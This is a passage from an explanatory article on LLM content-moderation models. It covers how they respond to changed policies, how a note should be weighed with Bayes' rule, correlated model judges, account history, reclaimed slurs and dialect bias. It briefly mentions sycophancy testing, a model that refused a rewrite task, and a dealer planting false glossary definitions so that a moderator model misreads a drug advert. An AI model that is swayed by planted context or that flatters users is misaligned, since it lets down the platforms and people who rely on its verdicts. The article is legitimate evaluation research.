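More flips didn't always mean more correct verdicts. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, the average of a model's accuracy on violating and acceptable items, so guessing scores 50%. Sorry-Bench has different categories, and its variants allowed or forbade whole kinds of request.

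| Rule | Labels | Multilingual requests | Multilingual replies | Novel requests | Novel replies | Sorry-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | safe/unsafe | 67.2 | 72.6 | 66.4 | 65.7 | 78.2 |
| Original | 1/2 | 68.1 | 70.8 | 67.5 | 63.8 | 78.1 |
| Variant A | safe/unsafe | 57.5 | 68.9 | 62.5 | 66.8 | 80.2 |
| Variant A | 1/2 | 68.1 | 69.3 | 64.3 | 69.0 | 82.7 |
| Variant B | safe/unsafe | 54.1 | 68.4 | 63.4 | 62.1 | 73.2 |
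| Variant B | 1/2 | 55.9 | 49.4 | 62.9 | 69.4 | 76.9 |

With the usual labels, changing the rule lowered accuracy in eight of ten comparisons, by 3 to 13 points. The two largest drops were on the multilingual requests. Switching the labels to numbers improved accuracy under a changed rule in eight of ten comparisons. But for variant B on multilingual replies, the switch lowered accuracy from 68.4% to 49.4%, no better than guessing.

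The numbered prompt also had a clearer layout. It listed what belonged in each class by topic, while the safety prompt defined severity levels and left the model to combine them. Layout probably isn't the main cause, since accuracy under the original rule was similar with both prompts, but a cleaner experiment would change only the labels.

### The ball-sports control

Most models could apply an unfamiliar definition when Alloula and colleagues tested them with an invented rule, under which any mention of a ball sport was unsafe and everything else was safe. On 240 generated texts (100 about ball sports, 40 about other sports and 100 about unrelated subjects such as photosynthesis), most models scored above 95%. Most also did well when the rule forbade other sports instead, or all sports. Llama Guard and Nemotron did much worse.

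The high scores show that most of the models can follow new definitions, even one that gives the word "unsafe" an arbitrary meaning. The earlier failures may still be partly due to the difficulty of the task, since spotting a ball sport is easier than deciding whether a French request about a conspiracy theory is neutral information.

A second version of the control addresses that objection by applying the same ball-sports rule to MultilingualPrompts, where nothing mentions sport and the correct verdict is always "safe". Most models got this right. The two Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small model from the AI company Cohere, got 15–45% of the items wrong, even though they could apply the rule to texts about sport. This is the study's clearest evidence of training overriding a written rule. Developers may want some of this rigidity, since otherwise anyone who could edit the prompt could turn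 a safety model off.

### Models that do follow a changed rule

Weng and colleagues got a very different result when they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one. As reported earlier, 32–71% of verdicts flipped. GPT-5.6-sol flipped on 59% of cases, always from unsafe to safe. Their models judged records of AI agents' actions, but the wording of the policies may matter more than the type of content. The strict policy told the model to choose "unsafe" when in doubt, and the lenient one told it to lean toward "safe". A model can follow such an instruction by becoming more or less severe on all topics. That wouldn't work for Alloula and colleagues' variant A, which loosens the rule on one topic and tightens it on another.

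The models in Weng and colleagues' study also seem to have flipped their verdicts too often. On clear cases, where the strict and lenient human labels agree, a change of strictness arguably shouldn't change the verdict, but the four smaller models still flipped on 30–68% of them, compared with 34–78% of ambiguous cases. Some of the flips on clear cases may be right, because the human annotators weren't using the study's exact policies. Still, a high flip rate shows only that a model responds to the policy, which it could be applying badly.

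Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a stricter test in *PolicyShiftGuard*. Their benchmark shows a model the same image under policies that require opposite verdicts. For example, a medical-education policy might allow a picture containing nudity, while a family site's policy blocks it. The *Policy Shift Score* is the share of these pairs for which the model gets both verdicts right, averaged over groups that share an image and a risk category. A model that always gives the same answer scores zero, and one that picks at random between passing and blocking gets at most about a quarter of pairs right.

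Gemini 3 Flash Preview had a Policy Shift Score of 50.6 out of 100, GPT-5.4 45.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 18.8 and Llama Guard 4 1.6. GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a specialised model, scored only 3.2 despite an F1 of 59.2 out of 100. It could often recognise risky content but rarely gave both verdicts that a pair of policies required. The task is hard because each prompt contains seven policies and a model can also fail by misreading the image, but the best general models still often changed their verdicts when the policy changed.

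### When an unchanged verdict is correct

A verdict that stays the same when the rule changes doesn't prove that the model ignored the rule. Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) come close to assuming it does in *Alignment Inertia*. They recorded the verdicts of two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with no policy in the prompt. They then supplied a permissive policy to see whether removals became approvals, and a strict one to see whether approvals became removals. They counted every unchanged verdict as "inertia". Between 10.2% and 80.0% of verdicts changed, depending on the model, subject and policy.

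However, many of the verdicts shouldn't have changed according to the study's own labelling key. The lowest share of changed verdicts, 10.2%, was Llama's on medical claims under the strict policy, which still allows claims that mainstream medicine supports. Llama continued to allow 94% of the true claims it had first allowed, as the policy requires, but the study counts these verdicts as inertia. The published rates imply that true claims made up about 60% of the cases. Excluding them raises the share of changed verdicts to about 17%.

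That is still low, as Llama left up more than four in five of the false claims it had first allowed, despite an instruction to remove anything without clear medical support. But it may have failed to recognise the claims as false. A model that mistakes a myth for established medicine will leave it up while still following the policy, so the error would be in the first of Alloula and colleagues' two steps. On posts that were offensive but not hateful, which the permissive policy clearly allows, Llama changed 67% of its removals to approvals and Mistral changed 82%.

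The problem also affects the study's findings on further training. After Barreto and colleagues trained Llama on posts labelled under the strict hate-speech policy, the share of changed verdicts fell from 48.0% to 21.3%, which they call paradoxical. Much of the fall came from posts that were neither hateful nor offensive, which the training labels said to allow. Of these posts, Llama removed 37.4% of those it had first allowed when the policy was only in its prompt, and 5.1% after the training. Its verdicts on these posts had improved, but the improvement was counted as resistance.

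A model's mistakes under the original rule can also hide a correct response to the new one. If a model wrongly flags a request for self-harm resources under Alloula and colleagues' original rule, Variant B makes that verdict correct, so it should stay the same. But the human labels would still count the item among the 15% that should flip. Balanced accuracy was around 67% under the original rule, so there were many such mistakes. The drop in accuracy is therefore better evidence of rigidity than the gap between 5% and 15%.

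An unchanged verdict is good evidence that the new rule had too little influence only if the model was right under the old rule, the new rule clearly requires the opposite verdict, and the model understood the content. Song and colleagues' paired score checks the first two conditions. The ball-sports test on multilingual requests largely avoids the problem of misunderstood content, because a model doesn't need to know regional slang to see that a request isn't about sport.

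### Training models to follow the written rule

Developers can reduce rigidity through training. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on examples in which the same content had opposite labels under different policies. They wrote stricter and more permissive versions of each policy, then made smaller changes, such as dropping one group from a list of protected groups. No single idea of what counts as hate speech could fit all the labels, so the model had to use the policy text.

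This method needs precise policies. If a rule only forbids "offensive content about protected groups", a model can get most labels right from general associations with offensiveness. It can rely on those associations less when the policy defines violence exactly and lists the protected groups. Precision likely matters in ordinary use too, because a vague rule lets the model rely on its training.

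CoPE reached an F1 of 91% on hate speech, compared with 87% for GPT-4o, a general model from 2024. On harassment, CoPE reached only 73%. The team built the data for both tests, and on an outside hate-speech benchmark CoPE and GPT-4o tied at 84%. Chakrabarti and Willner work at Zentropi, the company that developed CoPE.

Song and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they measured whether verdicts change correctly. Training on pairs of opposing policies raised a 7-billion-parameter model's Policy Shift Score from 4.8 to 72.1. The model scored 70.4 on policies not used in training.

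Alloula and colleagues warn that a more adaptable model is also easier to mislead with wrong or irrelevant information. In their experiments, the models that flipped their verdicts most often with correct notes also tended to flip most often with shuffled ones. Nemotron was the most sensitive model in every comparison. Steerability had no consistent link to either sensitivity or accuracy, so a platform may be able to find a model that follows its rules closely without overreacting to notes. The risk of being misled is greatest when users can influence the notes. For example, a dealer who gets a false definition into a platform's slang glossary could make a drug advert look like an offer of sweets.

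## What it means to weigh a note fairly

To judge whether a moderator model gives a note too much or too little weight, a tester needs to know how much the note should affect the verdict. That depends on whether the note is relevant to the rule, how reliable it is, and whether the policy allows the model to consider it.

### Relevance, reliability and admissibility

A note is *relevant* to a rule if it changes how likely it is that the comment breaks that rule. The same note can be relevant to one rule and not to another. Suppose a note explains that the comment "You people never learn" appeared in a thread about football supporters. The note is highly relevant to a rule against hostile generalisations about ethnic, religious or national groups, because it suggests that "you people" are football supporters. It is hardly relevant to a rule against insults of any kind. A note containing the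 site's instructions for resetting a password is irrelevant to both rules.

*Reliability* is how closely the note matches the facts. A slang glossary that only trained staff can edit is more reliable than one that any user can edit. A relevant note can still be worthless, for example if the software copied the topic from the wrong thread.

*Admissibility*, a term from the law of evidence, means whether the policy allows a note to affect the verdict. A platform might decide that a commenter's religion must never affect a verdict, even if knowing it would make verdicts slightly more accurate. Testers can measure relevance and reliability, but someone has to decide what is admissible and write it down.

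### A worked example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives how much a relevant and admissible note should change a model's estimate. Suppose a model estimates a 30% chance that a post violates a rule. The model then receives a note that an earlier reviewer flagged the post. Among similar posts, that reviewer flags 80% of those that violate the rule and 20% of those that don't.

Out of 1,000 such posts, 300 violate the rule and the reviewer flags 240 of them. The other 700 are acceptable and the reviewer flags 140. So 240 of the 380 flagged posts are violations, or about 63%. As a formula:

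P(violation | flag) = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

The calculation is shorter with odds, which start at 3 to 7. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times as often the note appears beside violating posts as beside acceptable ones, here 0.8/0.2 = 4. Multiplying the initial odds by this ratio gives 12 to 7, again 63%. If the reviewer had looked at the post and passed it, the ratio would be 0.2/0.8, and the chance of a violation would fall to about 10%.

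The words "on posts like this one" matter because a platform usually knows a reviewer's record over all posts, including the easy ones. On posts where the model's verdict is uncertain, the same reviewer might flag 60% of violations and 40% of acceptable posts. The ratio is then only 1.5, and the flag should raise the chance of a violation from 30% to 39%.

Outside content moderation, *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayes' rule to test language models for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The researchers ask a model for its initial probability that a claim is true, the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true and if it is false, and its probability after seeing the evidence. They then check whether the last figure follows from the others. Because a user's opinion can be real evidence, they also attribute the same opinion to an unnamed third party,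 and count as sycophancy only the extra shift toward the opinion when it comes from the user.

This method doesn't require known correct answers, so it suits disputed content, but it tests only whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another. A model that wrongly assigns a high probability of abuse to most posts in some dialect could pass.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that, across five model families, larger and more capable models made updates that were more consistent with the theorem. But it measured the correlation between expected and observed changes, so a model whose updates were always twice as large as they should be could still get a perfect score, even though overreacting that much would be a serious fault in moderation.

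### Notes that should change nothing

A *placebo note* carries no information about the correct verdict, and researchers use it as a control. The password instructions are one example. Researchers can also make a placebo that looks like evidence by tossing a coin for each comment and adding "A previous reviewer marked this comment as violating" whenever it lands heads. The sentence is then as likely to appear beside a violating comment as beside an acceptable one, so its likelihood ratio is 1, and a 30% chance of violation should stay at 30%.

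A model that changes its verdict in the coin-toss experiment isn't necessarily reasoning badly, because it can't know that a coin toss decided the label, and most real reviewers do better than chance. The experiment measures how much weight the model gives to such labels. Testing whether that weight is excessive requires a prompt that also states the reviewer's record or says that the label is random. The password page needs no such disclosure, because nobody could reasonably treat it as evidence about the comment.

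Models don't reliably pass even the simpler test. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that language models responded to confirming evidence roughly as they should, but that irrelevant evidence also changed their confidence when it shouldn't have.

An accurate label can also deserve almost no weight. Suppose a model reads a post, estimates a 63% chance of a violation and returns "violates". The software saves that label and shows it to the same model beside the same post. If the model treats the label as an independent review with a likelihood ratio of 4, its estimate rises to 87%, and a second round would raise it to 96%. This is *double counting*, because the label adds no information about the post beyond what the model used in its first estimate.

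The earlier label adds a little information if the model's answers vary between runs, since two runs average out some of the noise. It can't correct a misreading that both runs share. It would be more informative if the earlier run had used different input, such as the video attached to the post or the user's appeal.

Labels from other models are less independent than they look. If a panel has n judges and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the number of independent votes it is worth is roughly

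n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families pairs of sentences and asked whether one followed from the other. The average correlation between models was 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they matched the majority of 100 human annotators 90.9% of the time, whereas 99.99% would be expected from independent judges of the same quality.

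Newer models from different companies have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two chatbot replies. Together, the three were worth about 1.4 independent votes on both a general dataset and a safety dataset. On the safety dataset, their majority vote was right 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the average single judge. In a separate test with small models, adding a second copy of a model that differed only in its random training seed increased the panel's value by just 0.11 of a vote.

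These figures measure the statistical noise in a panel's average error, not how often its majority will be right. Neither study used social-media posts. But both give good reason to doubt a prompt that lists three models' flags as three separate pieces of evidence.

### Why a fair change may leave the verdict alone

Platforms act on verdicts, and a verdict may stay the same while the probability behind it changes a lot. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Meta turn probabilities into verdicts. The model estimates the probability that a post violates the policy, and the software returns "violation" if the estimate reaches a threshold. The team sets the threshold using a validation set (labelled examples reserved for such adjustments), based on how it wants to balance false alarms against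 misses.

Suppose a platform considers a wrongful removal four times as bad as a miss. It should then remove a post only if the chance of a violation is above 80%, the point at which removing the post and leaving it up have equal expected harm. The reviewer's flag in the worked example raises the chance from 30% to 63%, so the post should stay up. The platform could still use the flag by sending every post between 50% and 80% to a person. If a second reviewer with the same record and independent errors also flagged the post, the chance would reach 87%, and the platform should remove it.

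Very weak evidence can flip a verdict if the initial estimate is close to the threshold. With a threshold of 50%, a note with a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 flips a post that starts at 49%. Context-sensitivity counts only flips, so it can't show whether a model with a low flip rate is ignoring its notes, or whether a model that flips is giving them too much weight.

Testers can look at the probabilities instead, though they need to interpret them carefully. Liu and colleagues found that models which reason before answering tend to give probabilities near 0 or 1, because the written reasoning has usually determined the answer before the model gives a label. A single run may therefore show no change in probability, or a jump from one extreme to the other. They address this by running the model several times and averaging the probabilities.

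### Task-relevant information in forensic science

Forensic scientists have faced a similar problem. A suspect's confession is important to the case, but it doesn't show a fingerprint examiner whether two prints match. The National Commission on Forensic Science, a US advisory body, set out its position on such information in *Ensuring that Forensic Analysis Is Based upon Task-Relevant Information*, adopted on December 8, 2015. Information is *task-relevant* if an analyst needs it to draw a conclusion from the evidence under examination using the discipline's methods. Other information is *task-irrelevant*, even if it is true and would help a detective.

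The Commission's appendix leaves inferences from task-irrelevant information to police, prosecutors and jurors. A commentary from the same month, *more on task relevance in forensic tests* (2015), agrees that the expert should explain the strength of the scientific evidence and let the judge or jury combine it with everything else. Expertise isn't the only reason it gives for this division. It adds that a scientist is supposed to convey scientific information, not a mixture of scientific and other information. Also, if the confession makes the examiner readier to declare a match, jurors who hear about both will count the confession twice.

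The risk is greatest where the work depends on judgement. *Cognitive bias effects relevant to forensic science examinations*, guidance from the UK's Forensic Science Regulator, points out that many forensic fields involve subjective assessment and comparison, which unconscious bias can affect. Much of content moderation also involves subjective assessment.

A forensic examiner can leave the confession out because a jury will hear about it later. But a moderator model often makes the final decision, so nobody may ever consider a fact left out of its prompt. Withholding information is safest when a later step, such as an appeal or a decision about the whole account, can consider it.

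Forensic practice also suggests that it is hard to sort relevant information from irrelevant. Gardner, Kelley and colleagues (2019), in *What do forensic analysts consider relevant to their decision making?*, found no consensus among analysts about which information was relevant to their work. They concluded that each discipline has to agree on this before it can control what its analysts see. Researchers at CSAFE, a US centre for forensic statistics, add that even highly relevant information can bias an examiner, who might do better to see it only after making a preliminary judgement. Platforms likewise can't expect reviewers or models to agree on which information is relevant if the policy doesn't define it.

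### Whether an account's record should count

An account's history is the most disputed kind of note, and it is easy to add to a prompt. The sample prompt in Liu and colleagues' paper includes the username, biography, country, follower count and recent posts beside the content. The template doesn't specify which of these details may affect which decision, although the policies inserted into it might.

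In its October comment to the Oversight Board's project on LLMs, CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, criticises inconsistent enforcement against accounts with a large reach that repeatedly spread hateful content. It also explains how users can hide a post's meaning. One Instagram video carried the text "- 6 million" and a juice-box emoji, which stands for Jews because "juice" sounds similar. The video showed Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, so its meaning was clear. The same caption over a photo of a lunchbox would be much harder to interpret, but a string of similar posts from the same account would be good evidence of what it meant.

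Repetition can also be part of the harm. One unwanted message to a journalist may be acceptable, but the fiftieth is harassment. In *Board to Review for First Time Meta Approach to Disabling Accounts* (2026), the Digital Rights Foundation asks platforms to consider persistence and coordination, particularly in abuse of women in public life.

Much of the case against relying on a user's record comes from the same submission. The Foundation says users often don't learn which post earned them a strike (Meta's term for a recorded violation), so they can't contest it effectively. It also says platforms frequently penalise journalists and human rights defenders by mistake. If a model has misread someone's dialect three times, the three strikes make that person look like a repeat offender, which counts against their fourth innocent post. Judging each post alone prevents this and gives the same verdict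 to two people who post the same words in the same setting.

Counting a user's past strikes when judging a new post can punish the user twice for the same violations. Those strikes already bring the account closer to a ban. If they also make the new post more likely to be judged a violation, they can lead to another strike, which brings the ban closer still.

In its first case about a banned account, the Oversight Board largely separated whether the posts broke the rules from whether the ban was justified. Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) concerns an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who twice posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. The Board tested each of five posts against the rule that applied to it. It weighed the user's response to earlier strikes only when it considered the ban, and called that response "relevant, albeit not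 dispositive". The threats were the main reason for the ban, and the strikes showed that warnings hadn't worked.

The case also drew more than 750 public comments, largely from users who said they didn't understand their bans or disagreed with them. Some said that strangers had taken over their accounts. These complaints show why a strike is weaker evidence than it seems, but not how often strikes are wrong, because dissatisfied users are the most likely to comment. Meta's strikes expire after a year, which limits how long a mistake can count against a user.

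It is probably better to keep the strike count out of the verdict on a post and use it when deciding the penalty. The model should see the account's earlier posts, however, when the meaning of a post is unclear or the rule itself covers repeated conduct. Those posts can show how the account uses a juice-box emoji, for example. A note reading "four previous strikes" lacks that information and carries over any mistakes behind those strikes.

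### Satire, slurs and damaging facts

Consider an invented post: "Finally, a mayor brave enough to ban immigrants from breathing our air." The rule forbids hatred of immigrants but allows satire that mocks such hatred. The post comes with a note that the account's biography includes the word "satire". The note is relevant and admissible, but it may not be reliable. Suppose 60% of acceptable posts like this one, and 20% of violating ones, come from accounts with that word in their biographies. The note should then lower the chance of a violation from 50% to 25%. If hateful users add the word to their biographies until half of violating posts come from such accounts, the note should lower the chance only to about 45%. CyberWell warns that people already use humour and disclaimers to evade moderation.

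A note saying that the mayor yesterday proposed barring immigrants from public parks would be more useful, because the joke's author can't fake it and it suggests whom the joke is aimed at. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that moderation depends on context, time and intention, while LLMs rely on a distorted reflection of past language. Such a note addresses part of that problem, although a model may still fail to recognize the joke.

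When people use slurs about themselves, the main question is whether an added note is relevant. Meta's rule forbids content that "targets people with slurs", and one of the posts in the Board's case aimed an anti-gay slur at politicians. A man might use the same word for himself under a birthday photo, with a note that he is gay. If the caption is plainly about him, the note adds little, since the text already shows that he isn't attacking anyone else. The note matters more if he writes about "us" and the reader can't tell whether he includes himself.

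Now suppose he uses the word against a politician. The note should not change the verdict, because a gay man can also target someone with an anti-gay slur. A model that becomes more lenient in both cases is responding to who the author is rather than what the rule forbids. A platform could also reasonably treat such a fact as admissible when the author has stated it publicly, yet refuse to infer anyone's sexuality from their data.

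The hardest note to weigh fairly is a true fact that makes its subject look bad. Suppose a note on the earlier example, "You people never learn", which had a 30% chance of being a violation, says that the author has a conviction for a racist assault. If 2% of violating comments like this one come from people with such convictions, compared with 0.5% of acceptable ones, the likelihood ratio is 4, the same as for the reviewer's flag, and the chance of violation again rises to 63%.

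Bayes' rule treats the two notes alike, but the reviewer read and judged this comment, while the conviction concerns something else the author did. Of the convicted people who post such a comment, 37% would be saying something acceptable, perhaps about football. Counting the conviction would hold them to a stricter standard than everyone else for the same words, and they could do nothing to change that.

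A history of violence can be admissible under a different rule. Meta's policy on threats refers to a "genuine risk of physical harm", and past violence bears directly on that risk. The journalist in the Instagram case told the Board that the account holder had a history of violence and had stalked her offline. The Board found that her submissions supported the credibility and imminence of the threats, but it had no statement from him, so the reliability of her claims remained a concern.

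The importance of follower count also depends on the rule being applied. The Board thought that the user's large following made his threats more dangerous, while CyberWell wants platforms to moderate content consistently whatever an account's reach. These positions are compatible if reach counts toward the danger of a threat but not toward whether a word is a slur. A policy prompt that lists account details therefore needs to specify which rule each detail may affect. If the conviction predicts hostile comments, a platform that leaves it out will miss a few more of them, and it has to decide that equal treatment is worth those misses.

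## Notes about who is speaking and where a text comes from

A note about the author can be the most useful fact in a moderation prompt or a source of prejudice, depending on the rule. The case for including one is strongest when the text contains a *reclaimed slur*, an insult that members of the targeted group now use among themselves with pride or affection. The words alone may not show whether the author is a member, so without the note a moderator model can mistake affection for abuse. Under most other rules, an author's ethnicity, nationality or dialect doesn't affect whether the words are acceptable, so it shouldn't change the verdict.

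### When the author's group changes the meaning

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, measured how much an author's group can affect whether a post is judged harmful. They turned tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles into 109 templates, then filled the gaps with eight slurs for LGBTQ+ people. Transgender and non-binary annotators judged each post twice, first assuming that the author belonged to the group the slur names, then assuming the opposite. They labelled 15.5% of posts harmful with an in-group author and 82.4% with an outsider. The odds of a harmful label were about 25 times as high for the outsider, so a note about the author's group deserves far more weight than the reviewer's flag in the earlier worked example, which multiplied the odds by four.

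Much of the gap arises because the annotators followed a rule to count using a slur pejoratively or attacking a minority as harmful only if an outsider did it. If the rule banned these words for everyone, the same note should change nothing. The percentages also don't describe slurs in general, because the researchers chose tweets that an automated classifier had scored as highly toxic but that seemed potentially harmless.

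The annotators agreed on 83% of posts when they imagined an in-group author, but on only 69.5% when they imagined an outsider. They were more often unsure about outsiders who quoted a slur, discussed it or objected to someone else's use of it. Posts by in-group authors were more likely to count as harmful when the author applied the slur to somebody else.

Dorn and colleagues then tested GPT-3.5, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, which are now old models. Without a note, only 18% of the in-group posts that GPT-3.5 flagged were harmful, barely better than if it had flagged every post. Adding the sentence "An ingroup member wrote the following post" raised GPT-3.5's F1 from about 0.30 to 0.39 and made almost no difference to the other two models.

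Adding four worked examples, each with an explanation, helped more. F1 rose to 0.47 for GPT-3.5 and 0.53 for Llama 2, though Mistral's score fell. The published rates imply that GPT-3.5 flagged 45% of in-group posts, down from roughly 84%. At least two of the models could use the fact about the post's author, but they gave it far too little weight without the examples.

Reclaimed slurs can also explain why a system seems biased against a whole group. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) used 421 templates to test hate-speech classifiers on identical sentences about seven groups. Most of the differences in false alarms between groups disappeared when the sentences were identical. The differences in the original test suite came from reclaimed slurs, which it includes for only some groups. A team that saw only the overall rates might try to fix how its model handles any mention of gay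 people, when only a few words cause the problem.

A platform often doesn't know which groups its users belong to, and guessing may not help. In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) trained a classifier to estimate whether an author was part of the LGBTQ+ community, then used what it had learned to detect reclaimed slurs in Italian and Spanish. This method was statistically no better than a strong classifier without that step. A platform would need much better evidence to justify inferring whether its users are LGBTQ+.

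### The 2026 audit of reclaimed slurs

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested a wider range of systems on 300 posts from the IYKYK dataset. A hundred posts contain the n-word, a hundred contain an anti-gay slur and a hundred contain a sexist slur. Nearly half the posts came from Twitter, and most of the others came from DynaHate, whose contributors wrote text to fool classifiers.

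At least five members of the relevant community labelled each post. They had to assume that the author was also a member and choose between two kinds of reclaimed use or "neither". For about 59% of the posts, the majority found reclaimed use. A note saying that the author belongs to the group can't settle the verdict by itself, because the labellers already assumed this and the majority still did not find reclaimed use in about four in ten posts.

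The audit covered four general models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and WildLlama 7B) and four moderation systems (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard). Google's Perspective API, an older toxicity scorer, was a baseline. All date from 2024 or earlier. The general models and Omni-Moderation had to label each slur "reclaimed" or "derogatory" and give a reason. For the other systems, Chance and Chang counted a flag as "derogatory".

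They measured agreement with the annotators' majority using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. A program that always answered "reclaimed" would be right on 59% of these posts, but its kappa would be 0. Across all three slurs, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. If a model uses the two labels in the same proportions as the annotators, a kappa of 0.30 means it matches them on about two posts in three.

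Agreement was highest for the sexist slur and lowest for the n-word, where almost every system scored below zero and the best reached 0.04. Specialised systems were not consistently better than general ones. WildGuard, which its developers built to screen requests to chatbots, flagged every reclaimed post. Llama Guard 3's policy covers content that "demeans or dehumanizes" people, which reclaimed use arguably doesn't do. But the system put reclaimed and derogatory posts in the same hate category, and it flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the anti-gay slur at high rates.

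Some of the disagreement comes from the test itself. The annotators assumed an in-group author, but the basic prompt didn't mention the author, so the models had a harder question to answer. Chance and Chang also treated "neither" as derogatory. If someone describes being called a slur, the post is neither reclaiming the word nor insulting anyone, so both available labels are wrong. The community members also disagreed with each other, so a model can differ from the majority and still agree with some of them.

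### What happened when the prompt included definitions

Chance and Chang also tried a longer prompt that defined "reclaimed" and "derogatory". It also told the model to act as an expert in sociolinguistics, described eight contexts in which people use slurs, and told the model to assume that the author belonged to the community. Any improvement could therefore come from the note about the author instead of the definitions.

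The longer prompt raised F1 for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 but lowered it for Llama 3.1 and WildLlama. The size of the gains is uncertain because the paper gives a range of 0.11 to 0.27 in one place and a maximum of 0.19 in another. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation, both with the longer prompt, beat the 59% accuracy of always answering "reclaimed". WildLlama did especially badly at naming the context, where its accuracy fell from 28% to 5%, below the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight options.

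Chance and Chang ran a simpler test on ShieldGemma, adding only a statement to its hate-speech policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts, as the new policy requires, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the two drops were almost equal (0.15 and 0.13), and for the sexist slur, the drop was larger for derogatory posts. The exception made the system more lenient in general, with only a limited ability to tell reclaimed posts from derogatory ones. That helps when false alarms are the main problem, but it risks missing more violations.

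The models' stated reasons changed more consistently than their labels. Chance and Chang looked for the words most characteristic of the reasons given for each label. Without definitions, the models mentioned features of the post, such as emoji, playfulness or a reply to abuse. With definitions, they mostly repeated the prompt. "Identity", "camaraderie" and "pride" became leading terms for reclaimed uses of all three slurs, and "low opinion" recurred in the reasons for derogatory ones. "Reclamatory", a word from the longer prompt, became the top term in reasons for labelling uses of the n-word derogatory, presumably because the models wrote that the use was not reclamatory.

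Chance and Chang conclude that the models used the definitions to describe their decisions, often without reasoning from them. They acknowledge that the word counts are only suggestive. A careful moderator would also use the rule's terms when explaining a decision, and word counts don't show whether the moderator checked those terms against the post. The labels are better evidence, because if Llama 3.1 and WildLlama had been applying the definitions well, the labels they changed should have been right more often than wrong, and generally they weren't.

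Paschalides and Pallis (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, found something similar for hate speech in general. They tested decision models, which choose from fixed answers as Jev does, on four datasets. Adding definitions changed up to 28% of the predictions but didn't consistently improve them. Neither study rules out that better prompts could help, and Dorn and colleagues' results suggest that some models may learn a distinction from worked examples that they don't learn from a definition.

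### Ethnicity and dialect

Human judgements also change with information about the speaker. In a 2019 experiment, Sap, Card and colleagues found that annotators were less likely to call a tweet in African-American English offensive when they were made aware of its dialect. This change is warranted if the dialect explains what a phrase means to the people who use it, but not if the annotators already understood the tweet and applied a laxer standard.

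Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Who Speaks Matters*, ran a related test on four models. They marked each of 3,000 sentences, 600 of them hateful, as coming from an African-American, British, Indian, Jamaican or Singaporean speaker. In one version, they named the speaker's ethnicity before quoting the sentence, as in "The Indian person said". In the other, Llama-3-8B rewrote the sentence in a dialect. The table gives the lowest and highest flip rates across the five groups.

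| Model | Ethnicity named | Rewritten in dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.4–24.0% | 12.1–15.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 3.0–3.7% | 8.9–12.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 9.5–13.3% | 20.0–23.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 1.8–2.3% | 7.7–10.7% |

The prompt asked only whether the text was hateful. For most sentences the speaker's ethnicity shouldn't affect the answer, though an in-group slur would be an exception. But naming the speaker also turns the sentence into a quotation, and a model might reasonably treat quoted hate differently. A version beginning "The person said" would have separated the effect of quotation from the effect of ethnicity.

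Without that control, the differences between groups are more informative than the flip rates themselves. GPT-4-turbo's highest and lowest rates were only half a percentage point apart. Llama-3-8B's rate was 24.0% with an African-American speaker and 12.7% with a British one. The quotation format was the same for both speakers, so this gap is good evidence that ethnicity itself affected the smaller model.

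The dialect results are harder to interpret because some rewrites changed the meaning. One original sentence expresses a wish to shoot children. In the "British" version, the speaker thinks "a good ol' fashioned British bashing" would sort them out. Llama-3-8B labelled the original hateful and the British version not hateful, which may be a fair response to a milder threat. The Indian and Jamaican versions kept the wish to shoot, and the model labelled both hateful. Another 372 of the 15,000 rewrites are apologies from Llama-3-8B, which had refused the task. If these stayed in the test, they could account for up to 2.5 points of the average flip rate.

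Malik and colleagues checked a sample of the rewrites and concluded that the dialect hadn't changed the meaning, but this example suggests they were too lenient. Their finding that dialect changes more verdicts than a stated ethnicity is therefore uncertain. They also report that African-American and Jamaican markers were more likely than the others to change a verdict from "not hateful" to "hateful". This direction is more worrying because it means that people who have said nothing wrong are flagged.

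Outside moderation, naming a speaker's dialect can bias a model more than showing it text written in that dialect. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) compared these approaches by having models associate speakers with traits. Bias differed significantly between the two kinds of prompt in 44 of 60 comparisons, and naming the dialect produced more bias in 70% of those. Although a platform can't avoid receiving posts in dialect, it can easily leave out a line that names the dialect when the post is clear without it.

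### The same opinion from a different country

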